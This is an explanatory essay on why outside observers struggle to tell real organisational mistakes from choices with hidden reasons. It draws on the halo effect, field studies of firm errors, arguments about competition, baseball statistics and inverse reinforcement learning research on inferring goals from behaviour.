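Descriptions of a company's culture are especially unreliable when the person giving them knows its profits. Phil Rosenzweig, a professor of business strategy, argued this in *The Halo Effect* (2007). When profits rise, observers praise a company that sticks to one product as focused and a chief executive who decides alone as decisive. When profits fall, they call the company complacent and the executive autocratic for the same behaviour.

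The students who read about the Gurkha war also gave a fact more weight when it seemed to explain the outcome they had read. One sentence said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7 if they had read that the British won, but at 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. A business journalist who already knows which company failed can easily pick out the facts that seem to explain the failure.

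The halo effect also affects research into what makes companies succeed. Suppose open debate has no effect on profits, but managers at profitable companies remember their meetings as more open. A researcher who surveys managers after the annual results will then find that companies with reportedly more open meetings make more money. To avoid this, she would have to measure openness without relying on people who know the results, for example by counting objections in recordings of the meetings.

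The halo effect can make an outside observer too lenient rather than too harsh. If a famous company buys a start-up at a price that makes no sense to her, she may assume that its managers know something she doesn't, though she would probably call the same purchase a blunder if an obscure firm made it. The managers may indeed know more, but she is trusting them because of earlier successes that may have had little to do with how they buy companies.

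She may also believe the company's published reasons, which its managers and lawyers write for particular readers. Suppose a company closes a regional office. It tells investors that the closure will save money and tells staff that teams work better under one roof. Its lawyers make sure the minutes record that the board considered three alternatives, since courts tend to defer to directors who followed a careful process. All these statements may be true even if the chief executive closed the office because he didn't get on with the person who ran it.

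### From analyst to insider

Doug Shapiro judged companies as a Wall Street analyst for more than a decade before he went to work for one. In *Why Companies Make Obviously Sh***y Decisions*, he recalls that as an analyst he had a romantic idea of how big companies make decisions. He assumed they had clear objectives, good analysis, a rigorous process, open debate and private information, so he expected there to be good reasons that he couldn't see.

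He lost this belief at the media company Time Warner, which he joined in early 2008. On his first day in charge of investor relations, the company announced it was buying Bebo, then the third-largest social network, for $825 million. He spent the day on the phone to furious investors. One told him the deal failed her "eight-second" rule: if she could see within eight seconds that a deal was bad, it would turn out to be really bad. Two years later AOL, which had since separated from Time Warner, reportedly sold Bebo for less than $10 million.

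The investors objected on the day of the announcement, so their objections weren't based on hindsight. Time Warner lost more than $2.5 billion of market value in two days, about three times what it was paying for Bebo, so even if investors thought Bebo was worthless, that would explain only about a third of the fall. Shapiro says that investors took the deal as a sign that the new chief executive, Jeff Bewkes, would spend their money badly. He thinks they were wrong, and that Bewkes turned out to be very good with capital. But Shapiro worked for Bewkes, and part of his evidence is that Bewkes sold the company before the shares of big media companies fell. That timing may have been luck.

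Shapiro now attributes almost all obviously bad corporate decisions to at least one of three causes: companies decide too fast or on a hunch, people jump to conclusions and then don't examine them objectively, or decision-makers put their own interests first. The first two are forms of bounded rationality, while self-interest is a hidden local reason. He considers self-interest the hardest to fix, because that usually takes a change of leadership.

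Shapiro's examples of self-interest are reasons that no company would publish. A chief executive might buy another firm because consultants would then compare his pay with that of the heads of larger companies, or start a new venture so that the press and the board see him doing something. Shapiro offers these as possibilities and names no cases. He also writes that the analysis behind a decision is often just for show, because an executive has already made the choice. Even an outsider who obtained the internal papers might therefore be reading a justification written afterwards.

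His experience is a good reason not to be too charitable to companies, but it can't show how often they decide badly. He chose Bebo as an example because it was one of the worst decisions he saw, and he says Time Warner also made many good ones. He doesn't say which of his three causes led the company to buy Bebo.

### How a good observer can be wrong most of the time

We can't judge how much to trust the investor's eight-second rule without knowing how many of the deals she condemned turned out to be sensible. People tend to remember the times they were right. If real mistakes are rare, even an observer with good judgement can make a surprising number of false accusations.

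Suppose an observer reviews 200 decisions, of which 10 are mistakes. She flags 80% of the mistakes and only 10% of the sound decisions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound decisions | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

She is right about 179 of the 200 decisions, or nearly 90%. But only 8 of the 27 decisions she flags are mistakes, so about 70% of her accusations are false. Her readers will probably hear only about those 27, because people rarely write articles about sensible decisions. If she later publishes a book about the 8 mistakes she caught, she will seem to have been right every time.

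Her accusations become even less reliable if knowing the outcomes makes her harsher. If she flags 20% of the sound decisions instead of 10%, she makes 46 accusations, and only 17% of them are right. But if she flags 10% of the sound decisions and half of the 200 decisions were mistakes, she flags 80 mistakes and 10 sound decisions, and 89% of her accusations are right. Her accusations therefore deserve much more trust when the organisation often makes mistakes.

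Observers mostly notice choices that look odd, whereas in the example all sound decisions are equally likely to attract suspicion. An organisation with an unusual legal duty or contract will make odd choices for good reasons. False accusations will therefore tend to fall on decisions with hidden local reasons, which outsiders are least able to check.

### When an outsider's verdict deserves weight

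An outsider's judgment is most useful when the goal is clear, there are many comparable decisions, the data are good and feedback comes quickly. Poker comes close to meeting these conditions. The National Academies guide notes that the correct play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%. A player who always has a 51% chance will win more than half of 100 hands only about 54% of the time, so an observer learns little about her skill from one evening. Over 10,000 hands, she will win more than half about 98% of the time. Baseball offers similar advantages, and outsiders with statistics judged well there.

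A large merger is hard for outsiders to judge. The managers may want growth, safety or a bigger salary, and an outsider can't be sure which. A company might make only three such deals in a decade, each in a different market, and the results take years to appear. The company also decides which figures to release. Investors had some advantages in judging the Bebo deal because they knew the price, could compare it with many other acquisitions and had one clear goal, the return on their money. They had much less information for judging Bewkes, who was making his first major deal as chief executive.

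People also often get no feedback on the option they didn't choose. The man who took the $200 could learn from the roulette wheel what he would have won, but a hospital that keeps its fax machines never finds out how many referrals it would have lost by email. An outsider can sometimes estimate this by comparing the hospital with similar ones that switched, provided they deal with the same kinds of specialists and follow the same rules.

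She may also be able to judge one part of a decision but not the whole. With ten months of delivery records like those Tian and colleagues collected in Ontario, she could say with some confidence how often faxes fail to go through. To say that the hospital is wrong to keep faxing, she would also need to know what the law allows, what the specialists can receive and what else the IT department has to do this year.

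## How often do organisations make real mistakes, and does competition remove them?

If outsiders' accusations deserve more trust where organisations often make mistakes, it would help to know how often they do. Before counting an odd choice as a mistake, a researcher has to work out what the best choice was, show that the organisation could have discovered it at a worthwhile cost, and rule out any reason that would have made the odd choice sensible. Economists have come close to doing all this in a few settings.

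### Choices that firms reversed

In January 2014 Israel required prices to be multiples of 10 agorot, or a tenth of a shekel, because smaller coins no longer existed. Until then, about 45% of supermarket prices had ended in 99. Customers pay most attention to the first digit of a price, so 4.99 seems a good deal cheaper than 5.00. Under the new rule, shops could keep most of this advantage by charging 4.90, but would lose it by charging 5.00.

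The economist Avner Strulov-Shlain studied what the supermarkets did. *Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025), a brief on his work from BFI, a research institute at the University of Chicago, reports that the supermarkets changed about 40% of prices to end in 90 but 20% to end in 00. Raising a price from 4.99 to 5.00 instead of cutting it to 4.90 reduced demand by 5% to 9%.

At 5.00 the shop earns 10 agorot more on each sale than at 4.90, so lower demand alone doesn't prove that 5.00 was a mistake. Suppose a product costs the shop 3 shekels and sells 1,000 units at 4.90, for a profit of 1,900 shekels. At 5.00 the shop would sell 910 to 950 units and make between 1,820 and 1,900. If the product cost 3.90, the shop would make 1,000 shekels at 4.90 and slightly more at 5.00. It might then do even better at 5.20, since customers who look mainly at the first digit would hardly notice the difference.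 Strulov-Shlain therefore used a model to calculate the best prices from his demand estimates. He found that mispricing initially cost firms about 0.75 percentage points of profit.

Prices in Israeli convenience stores most often ended in 0, while those in supermarkets most often ended in 9. *Zero-Ending Prices, Cognitive Convenience, and Price Rigidity* (2022) allows that convenience store managers may have failed to see the advantage of switching to 9, but round prices may also have suited their customers.

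This is unlikely to explain what the supermarkets did, because they had rarely used 00 endings when they were free to choose, and they soon gave them up again. The share of prices ending in 00 fell from 20% to between 5% and 8% within a year, and to about 3% by 2018–2019. A product that moved from 00 to 90 was 15 times more likely to stay at 90 than to return to 00. Shops were also able to set 90 endings from the start, as they did for many products.

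A supermarket could have found the better price cheaply by charging 4.90 in one branch and 5.00 in another. Strulov-Shlain attributes the errors to too little experimenting of this kind. But a shop that tried 5.00 for a few weeks, watched its sales and then switched was also running an experiment, so some of the 20% were reasonable guesses.

Before the ban, shops had probably been making a less visible mistake by giving too few products a 99 ending. Nobody would have thought a price of 5.20 odd enough to investigate. According to Chicago Booth Review's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing* (2026), 65% of stores used 90 endings within a year of the ban, whereas 45% had used 99 endings before it. BFI reports that pricing ended up closer to the ideal than before the reform.

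Some firms change only after somebody shows them what to do. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free advice on management practices to a randomly chosen group of large Indian textile plants and compared them with plants that received less help. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year as quality and efficiency improved and inventories shrank. Within three years the firms that received the advice had opened more plants.

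The practices might not have suited these plants, which would have been a hidden reason for not using them. If well-run firms choose a practice because it suits them, their success doesn't show that it would help other firms. Random selection avoids this problem, because plants that had never chosen the practices tried them and gained. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle had been a lack of information. In a 2011 version of the paper, they write that many firms initially did not know that the practices existed or what effect they had. With this much to gain, even an owner who doubted that better methods existed would have found it worthwhile to look for them.

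### An offer that most firms ignored

The Indian researchers also found that owners often took several months to adopt a practice after becoming convinced they needed it. Firms can be slow even when the change takes a few minutes. Kellogg Insight's *Why Small Firms Take a Pass on Profitable Opportunities* (2025) describes a pilot study in which a Mexican card-payment processor offered a lower fee to about 11,000 merchants, and only about 15% accepted.

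Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Do Behavioral Frictions Prevent Firms from Adopting Profitable Opportunities?*, investigated why with a larger experiment on 33,978 firms that already used the company's card readers. The 2024 version of their paper describes the design. The company made no offer to 4,010 of the firms, for comparison, and offered the rest a fee of 3% or 2.75% for six months, in place of their usual 3.5% or 3.75%. The lower fee would save the median firm an amount equal to about 3% of its profits. To accept, a firm had to fill in a form that the company said took one minute. Among firms that received neither a reminder nor a deadline, only 27.7% had accepted after six months.

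The researchers had removed several common reasons for refusing a profitable change. Firms didn't need a loan, new equipment or the cooperation of their staff. The message went to the owner in nearly nine in ten cases so, unlike in Sialkot, there was usually no employee with a different stake. The company also sent the offer by email and text message.

They then varied the offer at random to test three other explanations:

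- If owners were forgetting the offer, a reminder should help. One sent on the seventh day raised acceptance by 3.9 percentage points from a base of 25.5%, an increase of about 15%.
- If owners meant to accept but kept putting it off, a deadline should help. An eight-day deadline raised acceptance by about 8% among smaller firms and had no effect among larger ones.
- If owners distrusted the offer, the company could gain their trust by keeping a promise. Telling firms in advance that a reminder would come, and then sending it, raised acceptance by a further 2 points, or 7%, compared with an unannounced reminder.

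Only 40.5% of firms opened the email before the reminder, so some may never have noticed the offer. But the reminder also raised acceptance by 5.2 percentage points among firms that had opened it, so forgetting was part of the reason some hadn't accepted.

Distrust may be a good reason to refuse. The form asked for the owner's national identification number, which a scam might also ask for. Suppose an owner would save 3,600 pesos if the offer is real and lose 30,000 if it is a scam. She should accept only if she is at least 89% sure it is real. In the survey that followed, announced reminders made a difference only among owners who said they generally didn't trust advertised offers.

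We therefore can't say that all of the 72% who didn't accept made a mistake. The clearest evidence that some did is that an unannounced reminder, which told firms almost nothing new, led about 4 in 100 to accept. The true share of firms that made a mistake is probably several times higher, because some owners will have missed or forgotten the reminder too. When the researchers asked owners why they hadn't accepted, 20.7% said they forgot, and another 23.4% had opened the email but didn't remember it. Others said they had run out of time, thought the form would take too long or weren't sure they would benefit.

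### Forecasts that barely improved

Money was also at stake when Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, asked 6,594 American firms to predict their sales through a particular payments company over the next three months. They ran ten surveys over five years. The median firm had two employees, and its founder or chief executive nearly always gave the answers. A forecast within 10% of the right figure usually earned $25, and in some surveys as much as $400. Only 18% of the 18,060 forecasts were that close, and on average firms overestimated their sales by 16%.

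Many of the other 82% were unlucky, because a small firm's sales are hard to predict. Firms outside the trials described below won 17.4% of the time, and would have won about 19.3% if they had used their last quarter's sales as their forecast. This still reflects badly on them, because they knew things about their orders and customers that last quarter's figure doesn't include.

The owners' beliefs about their own forecasts are better evidence of poor judgement. They gave a lowest and a highest plausible figure, and 39% of the results fell outside that range. When the researchers asked how likely they were to win, their average answer was 63%. Owners who overestimated their sales in one survey tended to do so again in later ones, including those more than two years afterwards.

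The researchers ran four randomised trials to look for the cause. To test whether owners lacked information, they had some owners look up their recent sales on the payments company's website before forecasting. This raised the success rate from 17.2% to 19.2%. To test whether owners weren't trying, they varied the reward. Each additional $100 raised the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and owners offered $300 or more spent about 110 seconds on the question instead of 50.

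The other two trials had no effect on the forecasts. Owners who practised on up to ten imaginary businesses roughly halved their errors in the exercise, but they didn't get better at predicting their own sales. Thinking about the best and worst cases first didn't help either. Even the improvements from looking up sales and higher rewards had disappeared by the next survey.

One possible hidden reason for the optimism is that it motivates owners, their employees and investors. The second trial gives this idea some support, because rewards above $200 almost eliminated the average overestimate. But the average overestimate accounted for less than 5% of the total squared error. Most of the error came from particular owners being much too optimistic or much too pessimistic, and from estimates that were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

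Bloom and colleagues calculate that looking up past sales paid about $300 an hour, and suggest that owners who didn't keep doing it were overconfident. The average prize was $83.10, so raising the chance of winning by 2 percentage points was worth $1.66 for about 20 seconds' work. The loss was smaller than the hourly rate implies, and a busy owner could reasonably ignore $1.66 every six months. But a bad forecast could cost the business much more. In one of the surveys, 76% of firms said that forecasts were among the three most important factors in at least one kind of decision, such as how many people to employ.

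### Paying more tax than necessary

Tax returns provide evidence from an entire economy, and the benchmark is fairly clear because a firm has no obvious reason to pay more than it owes. Under value-added tax (VAT), a firm charges tax on its sales, subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases and sends the government the difference. If it charged 180 and paid 100, it owes 80. If it forgets to list a purchase that accounts for 30 of that 100, it pays 110 instead.

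In Uganda, registered firms must list all their transactions with one another, so the tax authority receives two reports of each. *Strategic or Confused Firms?* (Almunia, Hjort and colleagues, 2024) compared these reports for 2013 to 2016 and found that the buyer's and seller's monthly figures differed 79% of the time.

A single mismatch doesn't show which firm was wrong. But most firms trade with many others, and if one firm's figures disagree with those of nearly all its partners, that firm is probably the source of the problem. The researchers used these patterns to estimate how much each firm contributed to the mismatches as a buyer and as a seller, then added the two together. Of 19,137 firms, 75% misreported in a way that reduced their tax and 25% in a way that increased it. The second group's errors brought the government an estimated $138 million, or about $29,000 for each firm in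 that group.

Two possible hidden reasons don't seem to explain all of these overpayments. First, a firm might leave out purchases to look too small to be worth inspecting, while leaving out even more of its sales. Counting sales and purchases together accounts for this, because such a firm still pays less tax overall. Second, a firm might hide sales to ordinary consumers, which nobody else reports. When the researchers assumed that every firm hid half of these sales, 17% still overpaid. To check that the result wasn't due to chance, they looked only at firms whose pattern was statistically clear, and 23% of those overpaid.

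They also compared what firms told customs about their imports with what they put on their VAT returns. In 34% of cases, firms claimed back less tax than they had paid at the border. Some of these claims may have been correct, since a firm can't reclaim tax on goods imported for private use. But firms that the first analysis had classified as overpaying were 4.9 percentage points more likely to claim back less than they had paid.

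The effort of listing purchases may explain part of the overpayment. Firms in the overpaying group more often filed a return showing no tax due. A firm that already owes nothing may not bother to list its remaining purchases, because Uganda restricts refunds and the firm would only get a credit for later. Leaving them out is a mistake only if the firm would later use the credit. Almunia and colleagues concede in a footnote that some unobserved behaviour that raises profits could look like a mistake in their data.

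The 25% could also be too low, because the researchers counted all misreporting that saved a firm money as strategic. Careless bookkeepers sometimes make errors in their employer's favour. If careless firms are equally likely to gain or lose overall, the true share is double the estimate, and about half of the firms are careless.

### What these rates say about an odd decision

None of these percentages is a general rate of mistakes, so none can be used to work out how often the observer in the earlier example would be right. Only 5% of the 200 decisions she reviewed were mistakes, which is why 70% of her accusations were false. If 25% had been mistakes, 40 of her 55 accusations would have been right. The Ugandan 25% is a share of firms, not of decisions, and a company that overpays its VAT every month may still choose its suppliers, staff and prices well. The Israeli 20% is a share of prices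 in the first months after an unusual reform, and the American 82% includes a lot of bad luck.

These economists also chose settings where they could measure error, with many similar choices, good records and a goal that is hard to dispute. This could make mistakes look either more or less common than they are. Researchers may prefer settings where they expect a surprising result, since a paper showing that supermarkets price correctly would probably attract fewer readers. On the other hand, supermarkets set prices constantly and see the sales within days, so they can learn from mistakes more easily than a hospital that replaces its communications system once in twenty years.

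Most of the firms in these studies were also small, and larger ones have more specialists. A survey that Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher cite found professional sales forecasters in 45% of American firms with at least 500 employees, but in only 7% of those with fewer than ten. But specialists don't prevent every expensive error. Gertler and colleagues cite estimates that poor pricing was costing large retail chains 12% of their profits and the taxi company Lyft $160 million a year.

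The biggest difficulty is still that outsiders mostly notice odd decisions. Suppose 20% of an organisation's decisions are mistakes and half of those look odd, while 5% of its sound decisions look odd. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 mistakes and 40 sound decisions will look odd, so 71% of the odd-looking decisions are mistakes. If complicated regulations make 25% of the sound decisions look odd, only 33% of the odd-looking decisions are mistakes. None of the five studies measured how often sound decisions look odd.

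They do undermine the claim that firms hardly ever miss easy profits. A visitor who sees a hospital sending faxes shouldn't be certain that the hospital has a good reason, but she can't assume a 20% or 25% chance that it doesn't.

### Why competition might remove mistakes

Many economists would expect the mistakes in these studies to disappear eventually, because firms that make such mistakes lose business to firms that don't. Armen Alchian gave a classic version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Before long the only people still driving would be on that road. An economist could predict where to find them without assuming that any of them had planned the trip well. In the same way, firms survive if they happen to do what their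 market rewards, and other firms copy them.

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise their profits. He compared businessmen to a good billiards player, who can't do the mathematics of a shot but plays as if he could. In his view, a businessman may decide by habit or chance, but if his decisions happen to be close to the most profitable ones, his firm prospers and grows. Otherwise it loses resources and can survive only if someone keeps adding more from outside.

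This argument gives outsiders a reason to be charitable. If a firm has done something odd for thirty years in a competitive market, the practice may be less costly than it looks. But Alchian's version supports a weaker conclusion than Friedman's. Alchian stressed that a firm survives by making a positive profit, which needn't be the highest possible, and that the profit may come from luck, so a surviving firm can still be badly run.

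Competition can remove a mistake only if the mistake costs enough to affect which firms survive or grow. Suppose two firms of equal size reinvest all their profits. One earns 10% a year on its capital, and the other makes a mistake that costs it a hundredth of its profit, so it earns 9.9%. The better firm will take about 760 years to become twice as large as the other. If the mistake costs half the profit, so that the second firm earns 5%, it takes 15 years.

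The market also has to stay the same for long enough. A mistake that costs a tenth of the profit takes 76 years to have this effect, so it will rarely decide which firm wins if the market changes every ten years. Copying can work faster than growth, because a firm that sees a rival doing better can change within weeks, but the firm has to look at what its rivals are doing. In *The Value of Competitor Information*, a field experiment with 3,218 personal care firms, nearly half of the firms in the treatment group seemed not to know their competitors' prices, even though these were easy to find.

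Even expensive mistakes can survive where competition is weak. In a 2011 policy brief on the Indian experiment, Bloom points out that 50% tariffs on Chinese imports protected the textile firms. Many of the best-managed firms also couldn't grow enough to take over the market. The courts were too overwhelmed to deal with fraud, so owners were wary of giving power to managers from outside the family, and a family can supervise only so many factories.

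Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher suggest in a footnote that owners can also keep the American firms with poor forecasts going indefinitely by putting in more of their own work and money. Friedman allowed for this exception, and it may apply to a large share of small businesses. A public hospital can also survive despite its mistakes if the government covers its losses and patients have nowhere else to go.

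### Winter's objection

The economist Sidney Winter thought the argument had a deeper problem. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), he argued that this year's profits improve next year's decisions only if successful firms grow and keep deciding in the same way. If a firm sets the right price by a lucky guess and guesses again the following year, its growth does nothing to spread good pricing. So competition selects lasting habits and routines, but is poor at selecting choices that a firm makes once.

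Winter's approach also explains why surviving firms may do badly when conditions change. Competition tests a routine only in the conditions that occur. Suppose one supermarket follows the rule "end prices in 99" and another the rule "stay just below the next whole shekel". As long as 99 endings are legal, both charge 4.99 and earn the same, so competition can't favour either. Once the law forbids 99 endings, the second rule leads to 4.90, while the first no longer gives a legal price.

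Something like this seems to have happened in Israel. According to Chicago Booth Review, Strulov-Shlain concluded that retailers had used simple rules that let them learn which prices worked without understanding why. Decades of competition had given many shops a good pricing habit, but when they had to replace it, many of them chose prices ending in 00.

A long-lived practice is therefore better evidence of a good reason if the firm uses it often, it affects profits a lot, and circumstances haven't changed much since the firm adopted it. Faxing referrals meets the first condition at a hospital that sends 50,000 a year, but it fails the third because email wasn't yet in common use when many hospitals bought their first fax machine.

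### A century of bad baseball decisions

Professional baseball meets more of the conditions than most industries. Teams compete fiercely, the rules change slowly and there are detailed records of every game. The programmer Dan Luu used these records to challenge the claim that seemingly inefficient practices must be efficient because a competitive market would otherwise have eliminated them.

In baseball, a player scores a run by getting all the way round four bases. The batting team's turn ends when three of its players are out. Luu takes from *The Book*, by Tango and co-authors, the average number of runs that teams went on to score from each situation, mostly between 1999 and 2002. Part of the table looks like this:

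| Players on base | No outs | One out | Two outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.555 | 0.297 | 0.117 |
| One, on first base | 0.953 | 0.573 | 0.251 |
| One, on second base | 1.189 | 0.725 | 0.344 |

A player on first base can try to "steal" second by running there while the pitcher is throwing to the batter. With no outs, a successful steal raises the expected number of runs from 0.953 to 1.189, a gain of 0.236. If the other side catches him, his team has nobody on base and one out, so the figure falls to 0.297, a loss of 0.656. If *p* is the chance of success, the attempt breaks even when

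0.236*p* = 0.656(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 0.656/0.892, or 73.5%. Luu estimates that only 5 to 10 of the 30 teams did better than this in any given season.

A team that stole bases badly might succeed 60% of the time and lose an average of 0.12 runs per attempt in this situation, or about 0.08 runs when Luu averages over all the situations in which teams tried to steal. Ten runs are worth roughly one win, so with 200 attempts the team would have about 1.6 fewer wins in a 162-game season. Luu estimates that teams lose perhaps four or five wins in total through bad stealing and other poor decisions during games, such as using a traditional but inefficient batting order. In 2002, a player who added five wins could earn $15 million or more, while $1 million was a generous salary for a manager.

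These are averages, and a manager might know something they leave out. The runner may be unusually fast, or the game may be tied near the end, when a single run matters more than the expected number. Managers do seem to have had some such knowledge when they called for a sacrifice bunt, in which the batter taps the ball softly and is out but a teammate advances a base. According to the table, moving a player from first to second in exchange for the first out lowers expected runs by 0.228 (0.953 − 0.725). Luu estimates that the bunts teams actually made lowered expected runs by only 0.027 on average, which would make sense if managers mostly chose weak batters and good moments.

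Still, teams eventually decided they had been bunting too often. They made 1,604 sacrifice bunts in 1999 and 1,667 in 2011, but only 925 in 2017, a fall of 42% since 1999. By then critics had been presenting statistical evidence against the bunt for decades. Luu attributes the decline mainly to managers slowly accepting this evidence, though changes in how teams played may also have made bunts less useful.

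Competition was slow to correct habits such as bunting partly because a major-league team that finishes last still plays the next year, and a better-run newcomer can't simply take its place. The pressure falls on managers, whom owners can fire, but luck makes managers hard to judge. If two teams would each win half of their games, and one hires a manager whose better decisions add four wins a season, that team will still finish behind the other by chance in about one season out of three.

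Luu points out that this discourages managers from trying anything new. If a manager abandons the bunt and loses, critics will blame the experiment and he may lose his job, whereas if he bunts as usual and loses, they can blame the players. So a choice that loses the team runs can serve the manager's own interests, and some of what looks like ignorance may have a hidden local reason. Some of baseball's most famous figures also ridiculed managers who did know the statistics.

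One reply to Luu is that teams sell entertainment as well as wins. Attempts to steal a base are exciting, and spectators may be willing to pay to see them even if some fail. If five wins are worth $15 million, the 1.6 wins that a bad team loses through 200 attempts are worth about $5 million, or $25,000 per attempt. That is a dollar per spectator in a crowd of 25,000, and less if television viewers are included, so entertainment could plausibly explain why teams stole too often.

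Entertainment is a much weaker explanation for the other habits. A sacrifice bunt gives away an out, few spectators would notice a slightly better batting order, and an intentional walk, in which the pitcher lets a batter go to first base without a contest, is one of the dullest plays in the game. Luu estimates that some teams lose half a win a season through intentional walks. Entertainment also doesn't explain why teams cut their bunts so sharply after 2011, unless spectators lost interest in bunts at the same time as managers began to accept the statistics.

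## Why can the behaviour alone not settle the matter?

A baseball team that tries to steal too many bases may want to win but misjudge the odds, or it may judge the odds well but want to entertain its spectators. An observer can't tell which from the attempts alone, because both explanations fit them. This is called an identification problem. It arises here because the team's choice depends on its goal, its beliefs and its way of choosing, and the observer sees only the choice.

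### One choice, three explanations

Suppose the hospital's outpatient manager chooses fax over email. She could have reached that choice in at least three ways, shown here with values in thousands of euros a year:

| Explanation | Value of fax | Value of email | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers fax | 100 | 80 | Takes the better option |
| She prefers email but errs | 80 | 100 | Underrates email by 30 |
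| She prefers email, but it has a cost that outsiders don't see | 80 | 100, minus a cost of 30 | Takes the better option |

In the second and third rows, she acts as if email were worth 70. The missing 30 is a misjudgement in one case and a real drawback in the other. Watching her send more faxes wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict that she will send them.

An observer who is free to assume hidden drawbacks can interpret any single choice as optimal. If the chosen option is worth *a* and the best alternative is worth a larger amount, *b*, the observer only has to assume that the alternative has a hidden drawback greater than *b* − *a*. "They had their reasons" would therefore fit the hospital equally well whether it sent its referrals by fax or by email. It starts to explain the choice only when somebody names the reason and says where it stops applying. For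 example, a €90,000 installation bill can explain why the hospital turned down email last year, but not why it would turn down a free installation.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that rationalises a whole pattern of behaviour in this way. They use a standard model in which people usually, but not always, take the better option, and the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. The formula sets each action's value to the logarithm of its observed probability. If a clerk faxes 90% of referrals and emails 10%, faxing gets a value of ln 0.9, or −0.11, and emailing gets ln 0.1, or −2.30. With these values, the model predicts exactly 90% and 10%. But the explanation amounts to "he faxes because he values faxing", and it does not predict what he would do if the hospital bought a new system.

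### Why watching longer isn't enough

Observing more behaviour does sometimes help. Suppose a manager attends a dull committee every month, and people who attend it tend to get promoted. She may want the promotion, or she may value the meetings themselves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem implying that this kind of ambiguity remains however much data an observer collects in one setting, even if the observer knows how she makes decisions. But if the committee stops leading to promotion, she will keep going only if she values the meetings. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their goals, apart from a constant that doesn't affect their choices.

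That proof relies on knowing how the person turns her goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know this. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program tries to infer people's goals from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and limitations. Her behaviour *π* is then

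*p*(*R*) = *π*.

A hidden cost is part of *R* and a misjudgement is part of *p*, so telling them apart is the same problem as choosing between the last two rows of the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know *π* completely, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. They prove that any reward function at all is still compatible with it. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. All of these explanations, for example, fit everything the outpatient manager would ever do:

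- She wants nothing and acts purely from habit.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always fails.

Nobody believes these explanations, but Occam's razor, the usual rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, gives little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program that predicts all of the manager's behaviour has 1,000 lines. A program describing any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour cannot be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward function would also predict her behaviour. The habit explanation is hardly longer than 1,000 lines, since it needs only the same program and a line that sets the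 value of everything to zero.

Even if the 1,000-line program works by calculating what is safest for patients and then adding the manager's typical mistakes, an observer can still call the whole program a habit. A preference for simple explanations also can't rule out that she wants to lose referrals and is bad at it, because reversing both her goals and her competence takes only two extra minus signs.

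The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers takes a short program. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest, but they would have to know it first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't solve the problem.

They also suggest that the true explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. They can't prove this. Their evidence is that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person over time, so these judgements must contain information that the behaviour doesn't. This is the weaker part of the paper, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the true explanation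 were as simple as the silly ones, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

Two sensible explanations of the same behaviour can also assume opposite goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds cards that only one hand could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold the one better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he does hold it. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but to infer her goal here from that, we would have to assume that she wants the same thing in both games.

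Yet people judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. The principle of charity is one such assumption.

### What an assumption can recover

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how much difference these assumptions make, using 12 kinds of simulated actor that moved around a grid towards valuable squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time, and half also made random errors. A program tried to learn both the actors' goals and how they planned. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward someone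 would collect by pursuing the goals the program had inferred.

When the program knew the actors' goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, it inferred the rest well enough to collect 89.5% of the reward. When it knew none of the goals but started by assuming that the actors were nearly rational, it collected 86.4%. With neither the known goals nor that assumption, it collected 2.6%.

Yet the program with neither advantage predicted the actors' moves best. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of an actor that planned perfectly, compared with 62% and 64% for the other two versions. An observer can therefore predict an organisation's behaviour well while having almost no idea what its goals are.

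The assumption of near-rationality worked partly because it was true of most of these simulated actors. A false assumption can make the results much worse. When the program assumed perfect rationality, it collected 67% of the reward on average, but only 7% for overconfident actors that also made random errors. The observer may see no sign of this problem in the calculation. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, if people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the method still yields a definite set of goals, but those goals may not be the people's own.

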